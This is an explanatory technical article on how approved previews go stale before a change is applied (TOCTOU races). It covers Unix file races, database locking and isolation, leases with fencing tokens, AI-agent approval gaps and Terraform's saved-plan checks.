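# When the world changes between an approved preview and the applied change

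## How a correct preview goes out of date

A manager approves the purchase of a plane ticket for $500. The purchasing system places the order hours later, after the fare has risen to $700, and the company pays the higher price. The manager read the original price correctly and the system bought the ticket she chose, but she never approved paying $700 for it.

In many organisations and computer systems, a person reviews and approves a proposed change, and a program or another person carries it out later. The approver looks at a preview, which is a statement of what the change will do. The check time is when a person or program reads the facts behind the preview, the use time is when the change takes effect, and the gap is the interval between them. If something relevant changes during the gap and the action goes ahead anyway, the result is a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) fault. A preview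 or approval is stale if its underlying facts have changed.

In the example, check time is when the system fetched the fare, which may be long before the manager clicks "approve". If the system drew up the request at nine in the morning and she opens it at five in the afternoon, her approval already counts as eight hours old when she gives it. *Approved Too Late* (Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik, 2026), a study of automated approvers, also measures age from the reading of the facts, not from the verdict.

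### The Unix file race

The idea comes from operating-system security. *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses* (Bishop and Dilger, 1996) traces it to two research projects that reported in 1976 and 1978, and its standard example is a race over a file in Unix. Some Unix programs run with the administrator's full rights even when an ordinary user starts them. Before such a program saves data to a file the user has named, such as /tmp/X, it should check that the user's own rights allow writing there. If so, it then opens /tmp/X and writes.

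After the program checks the user's permission to write to /tmp/X, but before it opens the file, an attacker deletes /tmp/X and creates a link with the same name to the system's password file. The program then opens the password file and lets the user write to it, although the permission check was correct only for the original file.

Unix looks up a path name afresh at every use, directory by directory, so anyone who can alter one step of the path can change which file it leads to. A file descriptor, the reference a program receives when it opens a file, points directly to that file and continues to do so even if the name changes. If a program opens the file once and uses the descriptor for both the check and the write, nobody can swap in a different file between the two steps.

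Bishop and Dilger found a new instance of the flaw in sendmail, a mail program. The program read a file's permission settings by name and, about seventy lines of code later, set them by name. An attacker who switched the file in between could make the protected list of hashed passwords readable to everyone. The next version of sendmail fixed this by using a call that works on the file's descriptor. A descriptor fixes only which file the program uses, so another process may still change the contents, much as a ticket's price can change even when a booking reference identifies which ticket the manager meant.

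According to Bishop and Dilger, a flaw is exploitable only if the program leaves an interval between check and use and an attacker can change the thing checked during that interval. For decades many people rated the risk as low, because an attack needed lucky timing. In *File-based Race Condition Attacks on Multiprocessors Are Practical Threat*, Wei and Pu cite an attack on the text editor vi that succeeded only a few percent of the time on files under a megabyte, but they argue that attacks depend much less on luck on machines with several processors. MITRE's public catalogue of software weaknesses now lists the fault as *CWE-367*. The GCVE vulnerability database's page on it, *Time-of-check Time-of-use (TOCTOU) Race Condition*, listed 1,408 records in July 2026, possibly with some duplicates.

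### What can change during the gap

Three things can change: the action, the world it acts on, and the authority behind it.

The action changes when the system runs a different version of a request from the one the reviewer read, perhaps because someone edited it after the review. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) describes a design for controlling AI agents, which are programs in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out. The design's security goals include preventing anyone from substituting a different effect after review or reusing an approval outside its scope.

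In the plane ticket example, the world changes while the action stays the same. *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) describes another such case, in which two sessions of an AI coding agent work on the same file. The first session asks for permission to write to the file and waits in a queue. Meanwhile, the second session gets its own approval and saves a newer version. When the first session's approval comes through, the software that carries out the write confirms who is asking, which file, which operation and which version of the permissions, and all four are in order. It doesn't check which version of the file is now in place, so the older write replaces the newer work. The researchers observed this in a single live run, which shows that it can happen but not how often.

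Authority can lapse even when the action and the world stay the same, as when the approver changes jobs or the company lowers her spending limit. It can also lapse because the facts change. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026), a design proposal, gives the example of an insurer's claims agent that may approve payouts below 5,000 dollars without senior review. The agent approves a payout of 4,800 dollars, but before payment a revised estimate puts the loss at 7,200 dollars, so the claim now needs a signature that nobody has given. A related problem occurs when software checks a package's signature at installation and relies on that check at every later run. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a literature review, places this under a recurring cause it labels "checked once, trusted forever".

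A correct preview can go out of date without an attacker. In October 2025 Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud-computing company, had a long outage that began while two copies of its own software were doing their ordinary job. The copies apply plans that set the network addresses where customers' computers find DynamoDB, a database service. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, each copy checks once, before it starts, that its plan is newer than the last one applied. While one copy was retrying after unusual delays, another applied a much newer plan. The slow copy then overwrote the new plan with its old one, relying on a check that had been correct when it started. A clean-up routine deleted the old plan as out of date, which removed every address for the service in that region. Customers could not make new connections to DynamoDB for almost three hours, and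 the resulting failures lasted into the following afternoon.

### Which changes matter

Most changes during a gap are harmless. If the airline sells a seat in another row, the manager's approval is as good as before. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, who study AI agents that operate web pages, give a formal condition that separates the two kinds. Write s_c for the state of the world at check time, s_u for the state at use time, and Bind(a, s) for the concrete thing or value that action a refers to in state s. A TOCTOU fault occurs when

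s_c ≠ s_u and Bind(a, s_c) ≠ Bind(a, s_u).

The condition is that the state differs between check and use, and that the same action refers to a different target or value in the new state. In the file race, the action is "open /tmp/X" and Bind returns one file at check and another at use. One of the researchers' test pages raises a ticket price from 500 to 700 dollars while an agent told to pay at most 600 is still deciding. The target is still the same ticket, but the value has changed. The second half of the condition implies the first, because Bind depends only on the action and the state. The first half alone would count almost every approval as stale.

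Read literally, the condition also makes a fare of 505 dollars a fault. Whether the manager would mind depends on whether she approved exactly 500 dollars or anything up to 600, so a preview that states a tolerance is less likely to go out of date than one that gives only a single figure.

Authority is also an awkward fit. If the company cuts the manager's limit to 400 dollars during the gap, the order still refers to the same ticket at the same price. Similarly, in one of the researchers' own cases, a one-time login code expires before the agent submits it. The code hasn't changed, but the server no longer accepts it. The natural fix is to check the whole read set, meaning all the facts a decision relied on, including those the approved change does not alter. Bhadane and colleagues do this with a read set that includes spending thresholds, authority rules and policy versions as well as the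 facts of the case. If anything in the read set changes, the case goes back for a new decision, while an unrelated event leaves the approval standing.

If the fare rises to 700 but returns to 500 before the order goes out, there is no problem under the formal condition. Bhadane and colleagues would still void the approval because the intervening change stays in the record. Their stricter rule will cause some needless second approvals, but the system doesn't have to decide whether a figure that has returned to its old value still has the same meaning.

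### How exposure grows with the gap

Standard probability gives a rough measure of the risk. Suppose relevant changes arrive independently at an average rate r, and the gap has length w. Cut the gap into n short slices. Each slice has a chance of about rw/n of containing a change, so the chance that none of them does is about (1 − rw/n)ⁿ, which approaches exp(−rw) as the slices get thinner. The chance of at least one relevant change in the gap is therefore

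P = 1 − exp(−rw).

| Gap | 0.01 changes an hour | 0.1 changes an hour | 1 change an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.02% | 0.17% | 1.7% |
| 1 hour | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 8 hours | 7.7% | 55% | over 99.9% |
| 3 days | 51% | 99.9% | almost 100% |

At a rate of one change every ten hours, an approval is almost safe after a minute but more likely than not to be stale after a working day.

The formula assumes that the rate is constant, that one change does not make another more likely, and that r counts only changes that matter to this action. Real changes tend to cluster. Colleagues edit the same records during the same office hours, and fares change several times in a day and then stay the same for a week.

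Shraga and colleagues took five simulators of software that adjusts itself to changing conditions, held each proposed action fixed, and tested whether the verdict on it would be the same some steps later. In a simulated online marketplace, the share of changed verdicts rose from 16.5% after one step to 32.7% after eight, with some dips along the way. In two other simulators, the share was already near 48% after one step and hardly moved after that. It may have levelled off partly because the measure compares two moments and ignores what happens between them. If a condition flips back and forth at the same rate r in each direction, the chance that it differs after an interval w is (1 − exp(−2rw))/2, which levels off at one half. The figures fit this explanation, although the researchers say that the curves alone do not identify the cause. Of the approvals that were correct when checked, between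 3.4% and 24.7%, depending on the simulator, were wrong eight steps later, with no adversary involved. A step represents a different length of time in each simulator, so we can infer little from this range about how quickly approvals go out of date in clock time.

How long an approval stays valid depends on how close the value is to the limit, as well as how fast it is changing. With a ceiling of 600 dollars and a fare that moves about 5 dollars an hour, an approval at 500 dollars should last about twenty hours, and one at 595 about one hour. Shraga and colleagues estimate each approval's lifetime by dividing the margin by recent movement, up to a cap. When they blocked approvals older than their estimated lifetime, the share that went wrong fell to between 0 and 1.8%. In the one simulator where they also measured the system's average performance, this rule did not lower it, but a fixed deadline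 for all approvals did. They call the estimate a heuristic because a sudden jump can invalidate an approval before its estimated lifetime ends.

Human approval makes w large. In the Unix race, the gap is the time between two consecutive requests to the operating system, and for a web agent it is usually the seconds its model takes to choose an action. A person has to notice the request, finish what she is doing, read, and perhaps ask a colleague. Requests also wait overnight and over weekends. She can't shorten the gap much without reading less carefully, which defeats the purpose of asking her.

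An average approval time can hide the risk from rare slow approvals. Suppose that 99 approvals in 100 take a minute and the other takes eight hours. At 0.1 changes an hour, about 0.7% of all approvals go stale, and the slow one accounts for more than three quarters of that risk. AWS's failure was similar, in that the process normally finishes quickly and the check failed when it ran slowly.

### Remedies

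Engineers and other professions have arrived at a handful of remedies, which they often combine.

- A lock stops others from changing something until its holder has finished.
- A version check carries out a write only if the record still has the version number that the writer read.
- Atomic execution makes the check and the action one step, so that nothing can change between them.
- Revalidation checks again, just before execution, that the conditions behind the approval still hold.
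- Expiry ends an approval after a set time.
- Binding ties an approval technically to the thing the person approved, so that it cannot authorize anything else.

In the formula, a lock reduces r to zero for whatever it covers, while revalidation and expiry shorten w. Atomic execution removes the gap between the final check and the action, but it is not always available. Jiang and colleagues point out that an outside program has no standard way to freeze a web page while it selects an action. Where a gap remains, shortening it makes the fault less likely but doesn't remove it, as MITRE also warns programmers. A company that places 10,000 orders a day, each with a one-minute gap and 0.1 relevant changes an hour, would still place about 17 stale orders daily.

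## Locks and version checks on shared records

Ana and Ben keep stock records for the same company. The record for one spare part shows 100 units. Ana has a delivery of 30 to enter and Ben has one of 20, and they open the record within seconds of each other. Before saving, Ana sees the preview "100 to 130" and Ben sees "100 to 120". Both previews are correct at that moment.

| Step | Ana | Ben | Stored quantity |
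|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | reads 100 | | 100 |
| 2 | | reads 100 | 100 |
| 3 | | saves 120 | 120 |
| 4 | saves 130 | | 130 |

The warehouse now holds 150 units, but the record shows 130. Ben's entry has disappeared, and neither of them has seen an error message. *A Critique of ANSI SQL Isolation Levels* (Berenson, Bernstein and colleagues, 1995) uses the same figures to illustrate the lost update, in which one transaction reads an item, a second transaction changes it, and the first then writes a value based on its old reading. A transaction is a group of reads and writes that a database treats as a unit, and it commits when its changes become permanent.

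A lock prevents this. Ana's program locks the record before reading it, so Ben's program has to wait until Ana saves 130 and releases the lock. Ben then reads 130, sees the preview "130 to 150" and saves the correct total. Each program has to take the lock before it reads. If Ben reads 100 first and asks for the lock only when he saves, he waits and then overwrites Ana's figure with 120.

A version check lets both of them read at once. Suppose the record has a version number, currently 7, that rises with every save. Ana's program sends the instruction "set the quantity to 130 and the version to 8, if the version is still 7", and the database compares and writes in one atomic step. Ben has already saved, so the version is 8 and Ana's instruction changes nothing. Her program has to start again from 120.

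What should happen next depends on what Ana approved. If she approved adding 30, the program can work out 150 and save it without asking her. If she approved setting the quantity to 130, perhaps because she had just counted the shelf, then she has never seen the figure 150, so she needs a new preview. If the program retries on its own in the second case, it passes the version check but saves a change she hasn't approved.

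### Kung and Robinson's optimistic method

A lock adds overhead to every transaction to prevent a conflict that may be rare. In *On Optimistic Methods for Concurrency Control*, Kung and Robinson (1981) give the example of two processes that each pick one of n records at random, and so need a lock only about once in every n transactions. The alternative is to run every transaction in three phases, without locking, and check for conflicts at the end.

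In the read phase, a transaction reads whatever it likes but makes its changes on private copies. The database keeps two lists for it: the read set, of everything it has read, and the write set, of everything it wants to change. In the validation phase, the database compares the transaction with those that have committed since it began. If T is the transaction and R its read set, T passes only if

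W ∩ R = ∅ for the write set W of every transaction that committed in the meantime.

T passes if nobody has changed anything it relied on. The write phase then replaces the shared copies with T's private ones. If T fails, the database discards the private copies and T starts again.

In the simplest version of the method, each transaction validates and writes inside a critical section, a stretch of code that only one transaction may enter at a time. Otherwise another transaction could commit between the check and the write, causing the kind of TOCTOU fault the method is meant to prevent.

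Kung and Robinson estimate that in a large database index with 10,000 pages at its lowest level, the chance that one insertion makes another running at the same time fail validation is below 0.0007. The optimistic method does worse with long transactions on busy data, because short ones keep committing first and the long one may never pass. To prevent this starvation, they let a transaction that has failed several times run once more while it keeps all other transactions out of the critical section, which amounts to locking the whole database.

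The three phases suit human approval well. A person can read and think for hours in the read phase without making anyone else wait, and once she clicks to approve, the program validates and writes in milliseconds.

### ETags, resource versions and dry runs

HTTP, the web's protocol, has its own version check. A server can send an ETag, a label for the current version of a page or record, with the content. The client returns the label in an If-Match header when it submits a change. If the label no longer matches, the server leaves the record unchanged and replies with status 412, "Precondition Failed". An earlier edition of the HTTP standard, edited by Fielding, lists preventing lost updates as one purpose of such conditional requests. As http.dev's *If-Match* points out, resending the same request is useless because the old label will fail every time. The client has to fetch the current version,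 apply its change to that version, and submit the result with the new label.

A version check protects a record only if every client that writes to the record uses it. Under the programming guidelines of Infusionsoft, a software company, a service should normally accept a change without an If-Match header and let the last write win, although stricter services may refuse it. One client that omits the header can therefore overwrite changes made by several clients that include it.

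Kubernetes, a system for running software on clusters of machines, gives every object a resourceVersion. A client that replaces an object sends back the version it read, and if the object has changed since then, the server returns status 409, "Conflict". A patch, which changes only some fields, gets this check only if the client requests it. Because the version covers the whole object, an edit to an unrelated field also blocks the change. One of the patch formats avoids this by letting the client test only a particular value, such as whether a counter is still 5.

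Kubernetes also offers a preview called a server-side dry run, in which the server takes a request through every stage except storage and returns the object it would have stored. The dry run doesn't reserve anything, so another administrator can change the object before the real run. Values that the server generates, such as a random name or a service's port number, will probably differ too. To tie the real change to the preview, an administrator can read the object before the dry run and send the resourceVersion from that reading with the real request. The resourceVersion in the dry run's reply is unsuitable because the documentation lists it among the values that clients should not rely on.

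Kubernetes checks versions one object at a time and has no transaction that updates several objects together, so applying a previewed change to five objects can end with three successful updates and two conflicts.

### Two purchases and one budget

A version check on the record being written can pass even when the decision behind the write is out of date. Suppose a department has a budget of 1,000 dollars and two pending purchase requests for 600 dollars each, stored in rows A and B of a table. Two managers each open one request at the same moment, see that the department has spent nothing, and approve it. The first manager's program updates row A and the second's updates row B. Neither row has changed since the managers opened the requests, so both version checks pass and the department spends 1,200 dollars.

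Berenson and colleagues call this write skew. Two transactions read the same facts and write to different ones, and together they break a rule that each of them respected on its own. The sets from Kung and Robinson's method make the gap in the check visible:

- The first approval has the read set {budget, row A, row B} and the write set {row A}.
- The second has the same read set and the write set {row B}.

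A version check that covers only written records would miss this conflict, because the two approvals write different rows. But the first approval read row B, which the second writes, and the second read row A, which the first writes. Kung and Robinson's validation checks what each approval read, so it would stop whichever approval came later.

If each purchase adds a new row instead of updating an existing one, Berenson and colleagues call the fault a phantom, meaning that the same search would now return a different set of rows. In their example, two people each see seven hours of tasks under an eight-hour limit and each add a one-hour task, bringing the total to nine. A version check wouldn't catch this either, because a new row has no earlier version to compare.

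Many databases use snapshot isolation, which has the same limitation. Each transaction reads the data as it was when the transaction started, and the database cancels the transaction if another has since changed a record that it also writes. *A Critique of Snapshot Isolation* (2024) confirms that this prevents lost updates but does not prevent violations of a rule that spans two records.

Serializable isolation prevents this overspending by guaranteeing that the result matches some order in which the transactions ran one at a time. If either purchase had gone first, the second manager would have seen 600 dollars already spent and too little left under the limit for her request. No order leads to 1,200 dollars in spending, so a serializable database cannot commit both purchases.

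Ports and Grittner (2012) explain in *Serializable Snapshot Isolation in PostgreSQL* how they built this into PostgreSQL, a widely used database. Each transaction still works from a snapshot, but the database also records when one transaction has read the old version of something that another is changing. The reader must then come before the writer in any one-at-a-time order. In the budget case, each approval has to come before the other, which forms a loop that no order can satisfy. PostgreSQL looks for two of these reader-before-writer links in a row, which every such loop contains, and cancels one of the transactions. This takes less computation than searching for complete loops, but it sometimes cancels a transaction that would have done no harm.

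This level of protection is not PostgreSQL's default, and an application that uses it must be able to retry transactions the database cancels. One early user was the Wisconsin court system, which kept records such as the status of warrants. It had hundreds of tables and more than 20 full-time programmers writing new queries, so working out by hand which transactions might interfere with each other was not feasible. For a single known rule, a simpler fix is to keep a running total in one budget row and make every purchase update it. The two purchases then write to the same record, and an ordinary version check catches the second.

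Serializable isolation protects only the reads made inside the transaction. If a manager's screen loads the budget at nine and her approval reaches the database at five, the two events are normally separate transactions, so the database does not connect them. The program has to read the budget again inside the final transaction, or keep the version numbers of everything on her screen and check them all at that point. A decision that writes no data can also go unchecked. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026), a study of groups of AI agents, describes three failures under snapshot isolation in which one agent read a ticket and handed it on while another agent was still rewriting it. Because the first agent had changed no data, the system never validated what that agent had read.

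The final check can use a broad condition or a narrow one. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) compares checks on a global version number, on the read set and on a predicate, which is a stated condition such as "this purchase keeps the total within 1,000 dollars". Suppose someone buys 50 dollars of stationery while a 600-dollar request is waiting. A global check would block the request, as it would if someone had corrected a supplier's address. A read-set check would ignore the address change but still block the request because of the stationery. A predicate check would allow the request because the total would be 650 dollars, which is within the limit.

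A predicate avoids needless second approvals, but it works only if someone has written down everything that mattered to the decision. If the manager said yes partly because nobody had yet bought stationery, the predicate misses a later stationery purchase. *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (2026) proposes checking the stated conditions of a pending action and then leaving the atomic write to the database. The extra check is there because a database can detect that a business fact has changed but cannot determine whether the change undermines the reasoning behind an approval.

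### Locks that wait for a person

A lock could also have protected the budget, if each manager's program had locked the budget and both rows before showing her the request. This works well when the lock lasts milliseconds. If other people want a record once an hour on average, then by the formula in the previous section, the chance that one of them arrives during a five-millisecond lock is about 1 in 720,000. If the lock lasts the eight hours that a request spends in a manager's inbox, about eight people will find the record blocked.

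Some of those people's programs will hold other locks while they wait, so other programs will have to wait for records that the manager never opened. Thomasian's survey *Concurrency Control* identifies this kind of blocking as the main way standard locking loses performance.

Waiting can also become permanent. Suppose Ana has locked a part's record and needs its supplier's record, while Ben has locked the supplier's record and needs the part's. Neither can continue. Databases resolve such a deadlock by cancelling one of the transactions, which matters little if a program can repeat it in milliseconds but more if a person has to review it again. *CoAgent* (2026), a design for coordinating AI agents, describes the same difficulty when a language model's work makes transactions last seconds to minutes. Locks that databases used to hold for milliseconds then last for minutes, and deadlocks become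 routine. A lock may still be worthwhile for an unattended program that finishes in minutes, as with the state lock in Terraform, a tool for managing computing infrastructure, but most human approvals take longer.

People also abandon locks. Ana may go home, or her laptop may crash, and the record stays locked until somebody notices. In a dispute over locks shared between machines, antirez (2016), who designed the Redlock locking method, called a lock without automatic release "basically useless".

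### Leases and fencing tokens

A lease is a lock that expires after a set time. If Ana disappears, Ben gets the record when her lease runs out. But Ana's program may carry on after that without detecting that the lease has ended.

Kleppmann (2016), a distributed systems researcher, describes the failure. Client 1 obtains a lease on a file and then stops, perhaps because its software has paused to free memory, which can occasionally take minutes. The lease expires, and client 2 obtains a new one and writes to the file. Client 1 then resumes and overwrites client 2's version. The HBase database once had this bug.

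Checking the time just before writing doesn't help client 1, because the pause may fall between the check and the write. The network can also delay a write that client 1 sent before the lease expired, as in an incident at GitHub, a code-hosting site, where messages arrived about 90 seconds late. The lease itself can therefore expire between a program's check and the write that relies on it.

Kleppmann's remedy is a fencing token, a number that rises each time the lock service grants a lease. Client 1 receives 33 and client 2 receives 34, and each sends its number with every request. Once the storage server has processed a write with token 34, it rejects any request with a lower number. Client 1's late write carries 33, so it fails regardless of how long the pause was or what client 1's clock shows.

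Client 2 has to send its token when it reads the file as well as when it writes. If it reads without one and client 1's delayed write arrives next, the highest token the server has received is still 33, so the write succeeds. Client 2 then saves a version based on its earlier read, and client 1's change is lost. If client 2 had sent token 34 with the read, the server would have rejected the late write. Kleppmann therefore recommends sending a token with every access to the resource under the lock.

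Antirez objected that the remedy assumes the resource can compare tokens. People often use a lock because the resource has no other protection, for example when a program calls another company's service or moves a physical object. He also argued that if the resource can reject a late write, there is little need for a strong lock. The two men disagreed about whether Redlock depends too heavily on computer clocks, but Antirez accepted that a client may keep working after its lease has expired, and described this as a problem for every lock with automatic release.

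His objection limits where fencing tokens can be used, but it doesn't show that they fail. Where the resource can compare numbers, that comparison keeps the data correct, and the lease mainly saves people from preparing changes that the server will refuse. The project behind etcd, a data store that many Kubernetes clusters use, offers a small demonstration of the fault and its fix. It treats fencing tokens and version number validation as the same technique. In the AWS outage, the equivalent safeguard would have been to compare plan numbers at each write, not just once at the start.

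If the resource can't compare numbers, a lease only makes a collision less likely. Kleppmann considers that good enough when a failure means repeating some work at a cost of a few cents, but not when it could mean giving a patient the wrong dose of a drug.

### The cost of waiting and the cost of retrying

Locks make people and programs wait, while version checks make some of them repeat their work. Ports and Grittner measured both effects on a simulated auction site where 85% of the transactions only read data.

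| Method | Requests per second | Transactions that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot isolation (allows write skew) | 435 | 0.004% |
| Serializable, by detecting conflicts | 422 | 0.03% |
| Serializable, by locking | 208 | 0.76% |

The system ran 3% slower with conflict detection than with snapshot isolation, and at less than half the speed of snapshot isolation with locking. Locking also had the most failed transactions, because of deadlocks. The workload favoured detection, since listing the bids in a category often conflicted with placing bids, and under locking each had to wait for the other.

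Whether waiting for a lock or retrying after a conflict works better depends on the workload. Agrawal, Carey and Livny's *Concurrency Control Performance Modeling* traced contradictions among earlier studies to the assumptions behind them. The methods perform about equally well when conflicts are rare. When conflicts are common, waiting performs better on a busy machine, because retries take capacity from other work, while retrying performs better on a machine with capacity to spare.

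Optimistic systems still perform worse when many transactions compete for the same few records. In the tests in *Epoch-based Optimistic Concurrency Control in Geo-replicated Databases* (2026), two such databases, GeoGauss and Ocean Vista, canceled more transactions and slowed down as more of the traffic went to popular records. CalvinDB, which fixes the order of transactions in advance, was largely unaffected.

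The formula from the previous section gives a rough comparison of locks and version checks for human approvals. If relevant changes arrive at rate r and each review takes time w, an approval passes its final check with probability exp(−rw), so on average it takes exp(rw) attempts. With one change every ten hours and an eight-hour review, that is about 2.2 attempts. A lock held for the same eight hours would need only one attempt but would block 0.8 other changes on average, each for about four hours. Most offices would probably rather repeat the review than hold the lock, especially since the reviewer only needs to look at what has changed. With one change an hour, however, the expected number of attempts is nearly 3,000, which makes repeating the review impractical. The remedy is to shorten the review or check a narrower condition.

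The size of the read set has a similar effect. If a single fact changes once in a hundred hours, an approval that depends on it has a 92% chance of surviving eight hours, but one that depends on twenty such facts has only a 20% chance. *CoAgent* identifies large read sets as a particular problem for AI agents, which tend to read whole folders of code to change one file. A failed check also throws away minutes of a model's work, and *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* recommends locks where that waste outweighs the lost chance to work in parallel. An agent that can't get the lock gives up before the model has done most of its work. The argument for locks is weaker for people, who can leave a lock in place overnight.

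### Facts outside the database

Locks and version checks cover only changes made through the system to data it stores. Ana can lock the stock record, but the lock won't stop a colleague from taking a box off the shelf. The record is then wrong, even though its version number hasn't changed. A supplier can raise a price without touching the buyer's database, and a manager can lose her authority to approve purchases through a change in a personnel system that the purchasing program never checks.

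If an outside fact is copied into the database, a version check can detect changes only to the copy. For example, if a program stores a supplier's price every hour, the check can pass even though the real price has changed since the last update. Asking the supplier again just before placing the order shortens the time in which the price can change but doesn't eliminate it. That requires the supplier, who controls the price, to either hold it for an agreed period or accept an order that is valid only up to a stated price.

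## Terraform's saved plans

Terraform, a tool from HashiCorp, creates and changes computing infrastructure such as servers, networks and databases. An engineer describes the infrastructure she wants in a set of text files called the configuration. Terraform records the resources it already manages, and their settings, in a state file. It compares the configuration with the state file to produce a plan, which lists the resources it will create, change or destroy. The state file can become out of date because the real servers run at a cloud company, where people can change them without using Terraform.

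### One plan from creation to apply

HashiCorp's tutorial *Create a Terraform plan* sets up a small virtual server at AWS with a randomly generated name. The engineer runs "terraform plan" with an option that saves the result to a file. Terraform finds an empty state, looks up the latest operating-system image, and prints a preview that ends "4 to add, 0 to change, 0 to destroy", without creating anything at AWS.

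People can't read the saved file directly, but "terraform show" prints it for a reviewer or converts it to a format that other programs can check. It contains:

- the version of Terraform and of the providers, the plugins through which Terraform controls each cloud service
- a snapshot of the configuration and the values of its input variables
- the state as it was before planning
- the action for each resource, with the resource's settings before and after

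After the review, the engineer or an automated pipeline runs "terraform apply" with the name of the saved plan file, and Terraform makes the listed changes without asking for confirmation. HashiCorp's reference page, *terraform apply command*, explains that Terraform treats passing the file as the approval. Without a file, the command creates a new plan and asks for approval. With a file, it accepts no further planning options, because the file already contains the results of those choices. HashiCorp's published source code stops the run with an error if someone tries to give an ordinary variable a different value on the command line.

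Terraform has no way to check whether anyone has read a saved plan, so a pipeline that passes it the wrong file has approved the wrong plan. Classmethod's *Recovered from remote state after Terraform apply failed midway* describes one precaution. The engineers shared the number of actions in the approved plan and its SHA-256 fingerprint, a short code computed from the file's contents. A pipeline that checks the file against this fingerprint just before applying it would detect a substitution. The engineers kept the plan file out of their code repository because it may contain passwords in plain text.

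Some inputs aren't saved in the plan file, so the reviewer's approval doesn't cover them. Terraform doesn't save the values of environment variables, which HashiCorp recommends as one way to supply cloud credentials, so the apply runs with whatever credentials the pipeline has at that moment. An engineer can also mark a variable as ephemeral, which keeps it out of the file, so someone has to supply it again at apply.

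### Lineage and serial

Before it applies a saved plan, Terraform runs a version check on the state file. A reply to kansberry, in *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, a thread on HashiCorp's forum, explains how it works. Each saved version of the state, or snapshot, carries two labels. Terraform chooses the lineage once, for the first snapshot in a series, and copies it to all later ones. The serial is a whole number that rises with every new snapshot. The plan file records both labels from the snapshot it started from, and apply goes ahead only if

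lineage in plan = lineage now, and serial in plan = serial now.

The serial shows whether the state has changed since the plan was saved. The lineage distinguishes between separate states, such as those of a test system and a production system that are both at serial 41.

Terraform also locks the state for the whole apply, so no other Terraform run that respects the lock can save a snapshot between the comparison and the change. An option turns the lock off, which HashiCorp describes as dangerous if others may be running commands at the same time.

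Suppose Carla plans to resize the tutorial's server from "micro" to "small" when the state is at serial 41. While her reviewer is reading the plan, her colleague Marcus applies a change that moves the same server to another network. His apply saves the state as serial 42, so Terraform rejects Carla's plan as stale. This is the right result because her reviewer approved a change to a server on the old network and may not want the same change on the new one.

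Now suppose Marcus leaves the server alone and only tells Terraform to track an old storage bucket that somebody created by hand. Nothing changes at AWS, but the state file has a new entry and its serial rises to 42, so Terraform rejects Carla's plan again.

*Showing what has changed on stale plan*, another thread on the forum, confirms that commands that only edit the state make a saved plan stale. The serial covers the whole state file, so a change to an unrelated resource also makes the plan stale.

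Even an apply that changes no resources can raise the serial. In the thread *Terraform state file behavior*, a user's apply reported 0 resources added, 0 changed and 0 destroyed, but Terraform still saved a new snapshot. The person who replied suspected that the provider was writing an updated identifier each time. The user kansberry reported a similar problem with two pipelines that shared a configuration. After the first applied a plan with no changes, Terraform rejected the second pipeline's plan as stale. An apply without changes shouldn't save a snapshot, and the serial stayed the same when kansberry tested a single run, so the cause of the rejection remained unclear.

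### Edits in the cloud console

In the third case, Marcus changes the server from "micro" to "large" during an incident, using AWS's web console instead of Terraform. This is drift, a change made outside the tool that manages the system. The state file still lists the server as "micro" and its serial is still 41, so Carla's plan passes the version check.

Terraform's refresh step would find the edit, because it reads the current settings of every resource Terraform manages from the cloud service. Since version 0.15.4, according to IBM's *New Feature*, "terraform plan" has reported any changes found this way, whereas earlier versions copied them into the state without reporting them. But in HashiCorp's source code, Terraform refreshes and plans only if the user has not supplied a plan file. Otherwise, it loads the saved plan and carries it out. *terraform apply when external change happens*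 (2021) describes the same sequence, in which Terraform checks that the state data hasn't changed and then executes the plan.

Carla's reviewer approved an increase from "micro" to "small", but the server is now "large". Applying the plan sends AWS a request to reduce it to "small", which may undo the fix Marcus made for the incident. If Marcus had deleted the server instead, AWS would probably return an error because there would be nothing to resize. If he had edited a setting that isn't in Carla's plan, the result would depend on whether the provider sends only the changed settings or all of them.

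The version check therefore detects drift only after a Terraform run has copied it into the state. HashiCorp warns people who skip the approval prompt to make sure nobody can change the infrastructure outside Terraform. The same precaution makes sense for saved plans, although it would have stopped Marcus from fixing the incident in the console.

### Using a plan twice

Terraform did not always compare serials. *Issues with Terraform State Management*, a set of early notes by the programmer apparentlymart, describes what could happen without that check. The plan file stayed in the folder after an apply, so someone could apply it again by accident. For many changes, the second apply failed with an error. In some cases, it created a second copy of the resources and the state recorded only the new ones, leaving the first set running but untracked. A plan with no changes also left the previous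 plan file in place, so a script that applied the plan file would repeat an old plan.

The notes proposed saving the state's serial in the plan and refusing to apply the plan if the current serial was different, which is how Terraform now works. The aim was to make the plan a single-use approval. Applying a plan that changes something raises the serial, so the same file can't be applied again. The comparison also catches changes by other people, as when Marcus moved Carla's server.

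This matters most when an apply only partly succeeds. Suppose a plan creates four resources and fails after two. Terraform still saves the two new resources in the state, and the serial rises. Running the old plan again could create those two a second time, so rejecting it is correct even if nobody else has changed anything. In Classmethod's case, an apply failed midway and raised the serial from 0 to 1. The engineers discarded the old plan and made a new one, which added two items and changed two. After approval, a single apply took about nine seconds and raised the serial to 2.

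The protection depends on Terraform saving the state successfully. If the storage service fails at the end of an apply, Terraform writes the new state to a local file and warns the user not to run apply again before uploading it. Until then, the shared copy may still have the old serial number even though the new resources exist. If a pipeline retries the same plan at that point, the plan could pass the version check and create duplicates.

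### Values that don't exist yet

The tutorial's preview shows the server's name as "known after apply" because Terraform generates the name only during the apply. AWS likewise assigns the server's identifier when it creates the server. The plan file marks these settings as unknown.

Terraform fills in these values while applying the plan. In the tutorial, it first creates the name "apt-zebra", puts it into the settings of the resources that use it, and works out a final plan for each of them. It then compares the final plan with the approved one. The action must be the same, and so must every setting that had a definite value in the approved plan. If the approved plan has "image A, name unknown", a final plan with "image A, name apt-zebra" passes, and one with "image B, name apt-zebra" fails with the error "inconsistent final plan".

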